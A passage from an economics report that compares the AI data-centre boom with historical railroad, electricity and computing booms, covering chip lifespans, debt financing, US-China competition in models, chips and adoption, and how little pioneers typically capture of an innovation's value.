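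One difference is that AI chips don't last as long as railroad assets did. Track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and locomotives ran for twenty to forty years. Power plants from the 1920s and 1930s lasted forty to fifty years, and much of the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s still carries internet traffic. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and newer chips soon make them obsolete. A start-up that bought a bankrupt company's three-year-old chips could not compete with rivals that had the latest ones.

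The other reason is concentrated ownership. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage, but they could not take most of the benefit. Railroads charged by weight and distance, knew little about which farms were most profitable and rarely farmed land themselves. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are in a stronger position. They own much of the computing capacity, have close ties to leading AI developers and sell their own software. They can see which of their customers' products are succeeding and launch competing ones, and they can charge for each use of a model without a regulator limiting the price. Kshirsagar concludes that the public could do badly either way, because the owners would keep most of the gains from a successful boom and a failed one would leave little worth reusing.

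The contrast between chips and railroads is real but probably exaggerated. An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, and a buyer who got it cheaply in a bankruptcy has little purchase cost to recover. Old chips are a poor choice for training the newest models, but they can still run existing ones. How long they remain useful matters a great deal to whoever paid full price. The $5.6 billion of equipment in a 200-megawatt campus costs about $1.9 billion a year if it lasts three years and $0.9 billion if it lasts six.

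Buildings and power supply should last much longer. They make up about a third of the cost of a campus, so in Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario Americans would spend more than $3 trillion on them by 2032. As a share of GDP, the annual spending would be about the same as the country's spending on electrification between 1905 and 1925. The power supply may be the most useful part, since a new grid connection can take several years and other industries need electricity too. The buildings are less certain to stay useful. Older data centres held racks of computers that drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each, while an AI rack can draw more than 100, and many older buildings cannot house such racks without extensive refitting. A similar change could make today's buildings outdated too.

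Trained models and the methods for making them would also survive a bust. A model doesn't wear out, although better ones overtake it. People could keep running an open-weight model even if the company that published it went bankrupt. Kshirsagar accepts that such models might be this boom's version of the cheap track and cable that earlier booms left behind. A closed model would help the public less, because it would pass to creditors or whoever bought the business. In either case, engineers would take much of their knowledge to new employers.

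The argument about ownership is harder to judge. Kshirsagar describes pairs of companies, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, in which the developer depends on the owner of the infrastructure. These pairs have become less exclusive. Wachter and Wachter report that Amazon has large commitments to supply its own chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Alphabet has agreed to supply its chips to outside customers. A developer that can choose among suppliers has more bargaining power. The steep fall in the price of using AI models would also be surprising if the owners could already charge whatever they liked.

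But investors' money is helping to keep prices low, and a crash that left only two or three suppliers could end the competition. Kshirsagar's concern about ownership therefore seems stronger for the years after a crash than for the present. Governments could also intervene, as they did with the railroads, though slowly. Congress passed the main law to restrain the railroads in 1887, and Kshirsagar notes that it took nearly two decades to become effective.

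### From profits to debt

American railroads paid for construction mainly by selling bonds. The big technology companies began their AI boom with a much safer source of funds, their profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. In 2020 the five largest spent about $97 billion on capital projects, which they could easily afford. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 their capital spending will for the first time exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

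In the third quarter of 2026, three large technology companies had more capital spending than cash coming in from their operations. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, partly because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Alphabet's figure also reflects a $5.2 billion European fine and a growing stock of chips for sale. The credit-rating company S&P expects a group of six large firms, including these four, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

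Demand is growing quickly too. Cloud revenue rose 39 per cent at Amazon, 48 per cent at Microsoft and 103 per cent at Google from a year earlier. Negative cash flow is normal while a company is building something that will earn money later, but the company needs reserves or outside money in the meantime.

More of that money is coming from lenders. Morgan Stanley estimated that big cloud companies would need $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, and that more than half would come from outside the companies. Debt would make up about 40 per cent of the total. About $800 billion of that debt would be private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such funds had already lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, almost 8 per cent of all their lending.

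Hyperion, a data centre that Meta began, shows how these deals work. The project will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta originally owned all of it but sold 80 per cent to outside investors. A summary of the research from Columbia Business School describes about $27 billion of borrowing through special-purpose companies, which are separate legal entities that own the assets and owe the debts. Meta gets the computing capacity without most of the debt appearing in its accounts. Investors who look only at the accounts of the big technology companies will therefore underestimate how much borrowing the boom depends on.

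The loans are mostly for the longer-lived assets. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that technology companies spend much of their own money on computing equipment, while outside lenders mainly finance buildings and power. Debt may cover 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of the buildings and power. A lender with a claim on a building is safer than one with a claim on ageing chips, provided the tenant keeps paying rent or another tenant wants the building. Some companies have started to explore borrowing against the chips too.

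Ahamed, writing in June 2026, finds the similarity to the 1870s frightening. He argues that each company may suspect the industry as a whole is building too much, yet has a strong reason to keep spending because the prize for winning looks so large. Rising spending then forces even the richest companies to borrow, which makes the boom depend on financial markets. Ahamed thinks the war in the Middle East could raise interest rates and reduce Gulf investment in AI, just as the Franco-Prussian War reduced European lending to American railroads. The negative cash flows in autumn 2026 support his point about borrowing.

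However, debt of 40 per cent is much less than the railroads had. Jay Cooke's Northern Pacific had almost nothing to sell until it finished its track, whereas Amazon's cloud business alone made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter. A sudden loss of confidence would be much more dangerous for Oracle, whose finances were already under pressure, and for AI start-ups that depend on raising new money. Chipmakers have invested in some of those start-ups, which use the money to buy chips, so the failure of a large one could hurt its suppliers and investors at the same time.

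Lenders do not seem to consider AI companies much riskier than other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge others. But share prices imply that AI companies will make extraordinary profits. Either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. A crash would also affect people who had neither lent to AI companies nor bought their shares. In the earlier booms Aldasoro and colleagues examined, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after the boom ended than during it.

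### The growth that the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter start with the same spending and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify it. Their key assumption is that companies invest rationally and so expect the last dollar they spend to break even. They consider this conservative, since companies normally hope for a profit.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. A "boom" is a sudden jump in the AI sector's productivity. The jump makes computing equipment more valuable, so companies want more of it. In the simplest version of the model, the relationship is:

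desired AI capital after the boom ÷ desired AI capital before = rise in AI productivity × adjustment for any change in the chance of further booms

If the chance of further booms stays the same, the adjustment is 1, and companies that want twice as much capital must believe productivity has doubled. Annual spending can rise faster than productivity for a few years while companies build the capital they lack. Wachter and Wachter expect the five firms to spend $1,090 billion in 2027, about seven times as much as in 2022, and calculate that AI productivity would have to be about 2.7 times its old level to justify that spending.

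On its own, that increase would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for two further jumps of the same size, each with a 50 per cent chance, to cover the more ambitious industry forecasts. If neither happens, the extra growth stays at 5 points and AI makes up 8 per cent of the economy. If both happen, AI productivity ends up about twenty times as high as before the boom. For that case, they report 58 points of extra growth and an AI share of 39 per cent in their abstract, but about 40 points of extra growth in their introduction.

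Even the lowest result is far above Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the tasks AI could perform, while Wachter and Wachter start with companies' spending. The higher scenarios are much less informative than the lowest because the 50 per cent chance only represents maximum uncertainty in the model. The model also assumes that wages and financing adjust without friction, which leaves out the problems that worry Ahamed and Van Nieuwerburgh.

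The calculation shows what companies would need to believe for their spending to make sense, but not whether they are right. The same method would have produced a badly mistaken forecast for the British railway promoters of the 1840s, who planned for far more revenue than their lines earned. The method has a further problem if Ahamed is right that companies spend heavily because they fear losing to one another, since each might then be making a reasonable bet on becoming the winner even if their combined spending could never pay off.

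### Where the money goes

Chips are the most expensive part of a data centre, and several countries help produce them. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at $4 million a rack, for a total of $4.7 billion, more than half the cost of the project. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Aldasoro and colleagues note that demand for semiconductors has helped exports and growth in Asia, and that it was a prominent factor in the Bank of Korea's revision of its growth forecasts.

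Imports also explain some of the disagreement about how much AI has helped the American economy. When a company installs an imported server, investment goes up, but statisticians subtract the import when calculating GDP because it wasn't produced in the United States. For the first half of 2025, the Council of Economic Advisers' figure was 1.3 per cent, while the investment firm PIMCO's *The Economics of AI Scale* estimated that AI-related activity added about 0.5 percentage points to growth, and said it would have added more if companies had imported less equipment. But imports don't fully show who earns the money, since the price of a rack includes a profit for its American designer.

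American construction firms and their workers receive much of the rest. Henderson (2026) reports in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* that new data centre construction had more than doubled in two years to $85 billion a year by August 2026. The value of new houses and apartments fell by $29 billion over the same period. Data centres may have displaced some of this building, but higher interest rates or weaker demand for housing could also explain the fall. Finished data centres employ few people, and several states that offered tax breaks to attract them are now reconsidering.

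The railroads and AI divide costs and benefits between countries in almost opposite ways. European money helped to build the railroads, and most of the gains stayed near the track. American companies and their lenders provide most of the capital for AI, but a business in Germany or Brazil can use a data centre in Texas. Most of ChatGPT's traffic already comes from outside the United States. Foreign users pay American companies for some of what they get, but they keep any benefit above the price.

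China is building on a smaller scale. TS Lombard expects the world to spend $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and the United States to account for more than 80 per cent of it, which would leave less than $160 billion for all other countries combined. Even if China spent all of that, it would be about 0.8 per cent of China's GDP at market exchange rates. The gap in physical capacity may be narrower than the gap in spending, because prices in China are lower.

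The state also pays for a larger share of the buildout in China. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, public spending on AI there is roughly six times private investment in Chinese AI companies. That private investment excludes what large Chinese technology companies spend on their own data centres, so the state's share of the buildout must be smaller than this comparison suggests. Public funding makes a sudden stop like that of 1873 less likely, because a government does not depend on nervous bondholders as Cooke did. But it could also let officials keep building data centres with too few customers, at the taxpayer's expense.

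## The United States and China: building AI and using it

The United States spends far more than China on data centres, but spending doesn't measure how good a country's AI is or how widely people use it. In late 2026 the United States leads in frontier models and computing capacity, while China leads in open-weight models, electricity and factory robots. Survey results differ on which country uses AI more. A leading-sector theorist would look first at the models, while a diffusion theorist would look first at the surveys.

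### The lead in frontier models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. By that index, every frontier model from 2023 onwards has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In November 2026 the technology analyst Dan Wang gave a similar estimate of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

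The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by spring 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months. CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public, so its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

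The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. On a set of very hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. When CAISI asked the models to rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

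This helps explain why other sources report that the gap has almost closed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Yet Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7 per cent in March. The two percentages presumably come from different tests, and neither can be converted into months. When both models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be close even if one model is much more capable.

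A model can also match the frontier in one skill and be far behind in another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks by asking models to exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

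The lead therefore seems to be four to nine months, which is very short by historical standards. If rivals can match a pioneer within a year, the pioneer's profits would have to be enormous to make its country the leading economy, unless AI speeds up its own development and turns a few months into a much larger advantage.

### Chips, power stations and robots

The table combines estimates of computing capacity from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, electricity figures from Wang, and robot counts from *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

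| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity that its companies control | About 70% | About 10% |
| Electrical generating capacity added since 2020 | About 200 gigawatts | Nearly 2,000 gigawatts |
| Nuclear power plants under construction | 0 | 39 |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

Wang also estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, and thinks its lead is still widening. He writes that American labs also earn far more revenue, though he gives no figures. They use this revenue to hire researchers from around the world, including many from China, who come for the computing power as well as the pay.

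China's advantages in electricity and robots are smaller than they look. Much of its new generating capacity is solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than coal or nuclear plants. In 2023 China generated a little more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It has five times as many factory robots as the United States but about four times as many people, so it has only about a quarter more robots per person.

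Open-weight models are the one part of AI development in which China is clearly ahead. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to 7 October 2026. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. China Daily also lists models from Z.ai, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi among the ten most used. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate China's position because they leave out what large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

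These releases come from many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese lab fails, others can continue, but they share a much smaller national supply of chips.

### How much people and firms use AI

CSIS collected three comparisons of AI use, made between July 2024 and November 2025. The software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research together ran one survey of organisations, the consultancy McKinsey ran another, and Microsoft estimated how many working-age people use AI.

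| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| Use of AI in business (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| People of working age who use AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% |

One of these measures puts China ahead, one finds the countries level and one puts the United States ahead. The results differ partly because different people were asked different questions. McKinsey's figures also cover regions larger than the two countries, and Microsoft may have less data on the use of Chinese apps than of American ones.

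Even within one survey, the ranking can depend on the question. SAS and Coleman Parkes found that more Chinese organisations used generative AI, but slightly more American ones had fully implemented it. CSIS reports from the McKinsey survey that 25 per cent of respondents in Greater China and 15 per cent in North America used AI regularly for work, but these are probably the people who used it *only* for work. Another 31 and 42 per cent used it for both work and personal purposes. Adding the two groups gives exactly the totals in the table, so total use at work was about equal.

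The surveys can't be averaged, but they suggest that neither country had a clear lead among firms and that Americans were more likely than Chinese people to use AI. CSIS calculated from Microsoft's figures that China still had far more users in total, about 150 million people of working age compared with 58 million in the United States. That would help Chinese companies gather data and test products, but productivity depends more on the share of workers who use AI well. All three comparisons predate the models of 2026, and use was growing fast. In McKinsey's surveys, it had risen from 19 to 56 per cent in Greater China and from 16 to 57 per cent in North America.

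A more serious gap is that none of them provides much information about intensity of use, which, in Comin and Mestieri's model, accounted for most of the income divergence between countries in the twentieth century. Cloud use is an indirect indicator, because a company that already keeps its data and software in the cloud can add AI to many tasks at once. CSIS describes Chinese firms' use of the cloud as relatively low, which suggests an American advantage but not how large it is.

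### China's AI Plus programme

China's government has made the use of AI a national goal. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, published "AI Plus", a programme for the ten years to 2035. Its six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

China's later targets are vaguer. It aims for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, China aims to have fully entered a new stage of economic and social development, but this target has no figure.

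The State Council does not say whether the percentages in these targets refer to people, households or firms. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables. China could therefore move much closer to 70 per cent simply because people replace their old phones, with little effect on productivity.

The instruments are more informative than the targets. The government wants to:

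- use state funding and public procurement to support AI companies, with long-term "patient capital" and ways to share the risk of failure;
- connect computing centres into a national network, with more of them in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper;
- build bases where companies can try out applications, and tolerate some failed experiments;
- improve shared datasets and write common technical standards;
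- teach AI at every level of education and retrain workers;
- encourage universities to give students course credit for contributions to open-source projects.

A related plan covers factories. Under the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, officials will select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". They also intend manufacturers to make extensive use of three to five general-purpose large models, alongside specialised models for every sector (CSET).

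Diffusion theory supports much of this, including the standards and technical education that helped American machine tools spread. But some of the government's other aims could slow the gains. The State Council wants AI used in dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill, and *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) reports that the authorities have pressed employers to slow job losses. This protects workers, but a firm will save less by adopting a machine if it has to keep everyone whose work the machine now does.

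### Ding's diffusion deficit

Before the State Council published AI Plus, Ding (2024) argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that China was much better at inventing than at spreading inventions. He objects that most assessments of China's rise focus on its ability to produce new advances, which is what patents, scientific papers and research spending measure. He compares China with the Soviet Union, which had plenty of scientists and could launch Sputnik but failed to computerise its economy.

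Ding described his method in an interview with Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. He sorted indicators from global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. The innovation measures include the research spending of a country's top three firms and the quality of its top three universities. The diffusion measures include the use of cloud computing and the links between universities and companies. China's average ranking was about 30 places lower for diffusion than for innovation, and perhaps more than 35.

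He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, as a rough test of whether a university could teach AI engineering to a reasonable standard. The United States had around 400 and China about 100. This gap is his main evidence that the United States has the better skill infrastructure for AI.

Both measures have limits. The ranking compares China's diffusion with China's own innovation, so a gap of 30 places does not show how far China is behind the United States. It is also unclear whether China is stronger at innovation than at diffusion in AI specifically. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that China still lags in original innovation. The university count measures research more directly than teaching, and it leaves out how many students each university trains. It also dates from around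 2023, before China called for AI education at every level under AI Plus.

Ding mentions high-speed rail and e-commerce as exceptions to China's slow adoption of new technologies. In testimony to a US government commission, Ding (2023) also accepted that innovation may be the better measure for other purposes, such as assessing a country's prestige.

Newer data weaken part of his case. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. China now has two million robots in its factories and no longer fits that description, though large car and electronics plants can buy many robots while smaller firms change little. McKinsey's finding that businesses in the two regions use AI about equally also casts doubt on a large deficit, since China is much poorer and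 poorer countries usually use new technologies less.

The cloud figures and Microsoft's estimate for individuals still support Ding. At the end of 2025, he still argued in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) that implementation matters more than innovation. On the evidence so far, China's deficit looks smaller in AI and robots than it did in older information technology, but nobody has repeated his full comparison using measures designed for AI.

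### Could China gain more from weaker models?

Some American writers think China has the better strategy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology writer Selina Xu argue that American companies are distracted by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task, while China concentrates on uses that will bring benefits soon. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line".

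According to CSIS, a model that suits a particular industry may become profitable sooner than a frontier model. If Chinese manufacturers build AI into their production early, they could become more productive even with weaker models and chips, and then invest the proceeds in better ones. Low prices would also help Chinese developers win customers in poorer countries. CAISI's tests partly support the point about price. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model in five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

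Whether this strategy works depends mainly on how good a model has to be for the most valuable tasks. The best American models of eight months ago may be good enough to read invoices or answer routine customer questions. For such tasks, a firm that reorganises its work around a slightly older model will gain more than one that buys the newest model and changes little. But if most of the value lies in tasks that only the newest models can do, such as difficult research, a country whose models lag behind will keep missing the most profitable work.

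CSIS is not convinced that China has an advantage in diffusion, and it points out a weakness in how China supports industries. The government usually subsidises a whole sector, which creates fierce competition and low prices. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. Customers, many of them abroad, gained, but Chinese firms had less to invest. If the same happens in AI, China could have cheap, widely used products but make very little profit from them.

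Wang has become more pessimistic about China over the past year. He used to think that China would win in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage, because of its electricity, its larger number of researchers and its coordinated efforts to spread AI. He now puts more weight on that shortage, on weak consumer spending and on entrepreneurs' fear of the state. Public attitudes still favour China. In a Stanford survey that Wang cites, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Workers who welcome a technology are presumably less likely to resist it, but companies still need customers to spend if they are to pay for new equipment.

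### How followers use what the leader paid for

A country that did not develop the best models can still get much of the benefit through open-weight models or by copying.

Users of an open-weight model don't pay for its training, and they can adapt it to their own work and keep their data on their own computers. The Chinese company Alibaba paid to train Qwen, for example, and the American company Airbnb uses it cheaply for customer service. CSIS notes that such cases complicate any comparison of the two countries, because some of America's success in adopting AI comes from Chinese models.

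These models are also closer to the frontier than they used to be. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to The Decoder, a British government institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Developers can copy closed models by distillation. They send a stronger model a great many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. They pay for the answers and a training run, but not for the failed experiments behind the original. Wang writes that distillation has helped Chinese engineers stay close to American labs. French and American engine makers built on the work of Boulton and Watt in a similar way, though copying now takes only months.

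Distillation mainly passes on the abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly in the cyberattack tests. The public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, so anyone copying them would collect few useful answers.

American labs can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or limiting who may use their best models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that a crackdown on distillation, combined with chip controls, could increase China's lag to nine months. But the labs also lose some honest customers when they limit access, so a company that restricts its model too tightly slows the model's spread.

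### Controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Wang, Chinese labs have to rent or smuggle many of the chips they need. Beijing adds to the shortage by restricting purchases from Nvidia to make companies buy Chinese chips. Wang thinks Chinese chips will take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. According to Yu, different Chinese chips often need different software, so developers spend time adapting each model to each kind of hardware.

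Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery failed. The most advanced chips are easier to control in one way, because very few companies can make them and owning a smuggled chip does not teach anyone how to make another. But a Chinese company can use chips in another country over the internet, which no foreign mill owner could do with a spinning machine in Manchester.

Ding's view that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself is a good argument against trying to keep AI methods secret, but a weaker one against chip controls. A French mill that had copied a British machine could run it for years without British help, but an AI model needs computing power every time someone uses it. A country short of chips may therefore have to ration the use of AI as well as research. The Foreign Affairs essay similarly argues that Chinese companies cannot easily match American companies'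 ability to pay the computing costs of serving customers.

It is hard to say how much the controls have achieved. China has a seventh of America's computing capacity but its models are only months behind, which suggests that chips are not decisive for inventing AI, at least while copying is possible. Without the controls, the lag might have been shorter. The controls could have a larger effect on the use of AI, but the adoption surveys are too crude to detect it.

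### Two empires and their debts

In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and Schmidt compared the United States and China to empires in an essay for Foreign Affairs. They think the outcome may depend more on who can afford the race than on who first builds artificial general intelligence. The essay appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026).

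The essay's argument starts from the scarcity of frontier AI, which needs energy, minerals, chips and huge amounts of capital, whereas earlier software was almost free to copy. A few companies in two countries control frontier AI, and everyone else depends on services that those companies could reprice or switch off. The essay compares this with nineteenth-century Britain, whose power it attributes to control of coaling stations, sea routes, telegraph cables and finance in London rather than to factories or patents. The United States has the best chips but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks advanced chips.

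Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe the danger of overstretch as a "trilemma", in which a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to keep all three. Their main examples are British. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. By 1945 public debt had reached about 249 per cent of GDP, and Britain could no longer afford its empire. The United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

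The comparison is useful because a country can lead in a technology and still be unable to pay for its other ambitions. But the examples do not quite show that a technology race ruins the leader. Britain kept a larger fleet than Germany until 1914, and most of Britain's later debt came from two world wars. AI has added little to the American government's debt so far, since private companies pay for most of the country's data centres. The trilemma fits China better, because its government and state banks carry more of the cost directly. In the United States, a failed AI boom would hurt the government's budget indirectly, through lower tax revenue or rescues of lenders.

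Open-weight models also weaken the claim that other countries must depend on an imperial centre. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. It would still have to buy chips, so the essay's argument is stronger for hardware than for models.

### What each theory would advise

If leading-sector theory is right, the United States should protect its lead for as long as possible by supporting the strongest labs, recruiting the best researchers, restricting chip exports and stopping distillation. By the same reasoning, China should concentrate its scarce chips in one or two labs and build its own chip industry, even if that makes AI more expensive for Chinese firms in the meantime. Publishing model weights makes sense for a follower that wants customers, but China would have good reason to stop if it took the lead.

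Ding's advice to the American government is much like what diffusion theory implies. He told Schneider that the country should train many more people to adapt existing models to particular businesses, partly through community colleges. It should also give more universities and small firms access to computing power, and might offer vouchers to help small companies learn from leading ones. He favours sensible regulation, because serious accidents could put people off AI as they did with nuclear power, and he warns against committing entirely to one kind of AI. But he considers the status quo defensible, since America's decentralised universities and companies already spread technology well.

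On this theory, China should carry out the duller parts of AI Plus, such as training ordinary engineers, writing standards and moving small firms to the cloud. It should worry less about having a national champion at the frontier.

The theories conflict most clearly over Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips. A leading-sector theorist sees the restrictions as a reasonable sacrifice to build an important industry, while a diffusion theorist thinks they keep a useful tool from thousands of firms to benefit a few chipmakers. The two theorists would also disagree about American companies that use Chinese models. A diffusion theorist would welcome cheap models from any country, as long as they are safe to use, but a leading-sector theorist would see each use of a Chinese model as a lost sale for an American lab.

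## How much pioneers and investors kept, across the cases

In most of the historical cases, inventors and investors kept only a small part of what a new technology was worth. The table compares the main cases. Its last column gives the time from an early practical version, or the opening of a railway, to a clear rise in productivity or income, so the numbers are approximate.

| Case | Pioneer | Main adopter | Who funded it | Who gained | Who lost | Years until the gain showed |
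|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and iron machinery | Britain | Britain | British owners of capital | Owners of capital, buyers of cheap cloth, later workers | Handloom weavers, workers in southern England | About 60 |
| Machine tools | Britain | United States | US armouries, then private firms | Firms that used the tools, and their customers | Blacksmiths | About 50, from the turret lathe |
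| Electricity | Four countries almost together | United States | Utilities and factory owners | Manufacturers with new factories | Some investors in utilities | About 40 |
| British railways | Britain | Britain | Private shareholders | Passengers and shippers | Shareholders of the 1840s | 20 to 40 |
| Indian railways | Britain | India | British investors, with a guarantee from Indian taxpayers | Those investors, and farming districts near the lines | Indian taxpayers | Few, in districts with a line |
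| American railroads | Britain | United States | Bondholders, many of them European | Landowners, manufacturers, promoters, buyers of grain | Bondholders, Native nations | Under 20, in counties with better access to markets |
| Computers | United States | United States | The US military, then business customers | Service companies and their customers | American electronics makers in the 1980s | About 50 from the first computer, 25 from the microprocessor |

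A country could pioneer a technology and also gain the most from it. Britain pioneered textile machinery and was its main user, and the United States did the same with computers. But British machine tools and locomotives helped other countries grow richer too. In electricity, four countries started almost level, and one pulled ahead by using it more.

The delay depended on how much else had to change. A railway could carry grain the day it opened, but a factory owner who bought an electric motor gained little until somebody redesigned the factory.

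The terms of the deal mattered as much to investors as the technology. Investors in British and American railways bore their own losses, while a guarantee protected investors in Indian railways.

The makers kept a small share of the gains in nearly every case. Pioneering cotton spinners earned ordinary returns, and American toolmaking remained a tiny industry. American railroads kept between 7 per cent and about a fifth of the total return on their lines, depending on the estimate.

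### Nordhaus's estimate

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2 per cent of the value they created from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits are those that companies earn from innovation, above a normal return on their capital. Nordhaus compared profits with productivity because Schumpeterian profits should rise strongly with productivity if companies keep most of the value of their innovations.

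The share is so low because innovators captured only about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and then lost about a fifth of their remaining share each year as others caught up. In a simplified example, an invention is worth $100 a year, and the inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and so on. Over 16 years the inventor keeps about $34 of the $1,600 total, or about 2 per cent.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over every kind of innovation, and some companies kept far more. It also excludes the normal return on capital, which partly explains why the railroads' share looks larger. The data end in 2001, before Google, Amazon and Meta made most of their profits.

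### Imitation and complementary assets

Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, offered the standard explanation of why pioneers often earn so little. Competitors can often imitate an invention by designing around its patents at modest cost, although patents protect new drugs and simple mechanical inventions fairly well. Pioneers also need complementary assets, meaning the factories, distribution, skills and customer relations required to earn money from an invention. If an invention is easy to copy and only a few companies own the assets it needs, those companies can take most of the profit.

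The CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, is the best-known example. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, describes how Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, displayed a scan of a pig's brain in the late 1960s. EMI launched the scanner in the United States in 1973. It was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays, but it was much more complicated than most hospital equipment, so customers needed training and servicing that EMI could not easily provide.

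Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. Two American companies, General Electric and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had taken the lead from EMI, and General Electric soon overtook both. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the year the collapse of EMI's scanner business forced the company to accept a takeover. EMI still received royalties, but others made most of the money.

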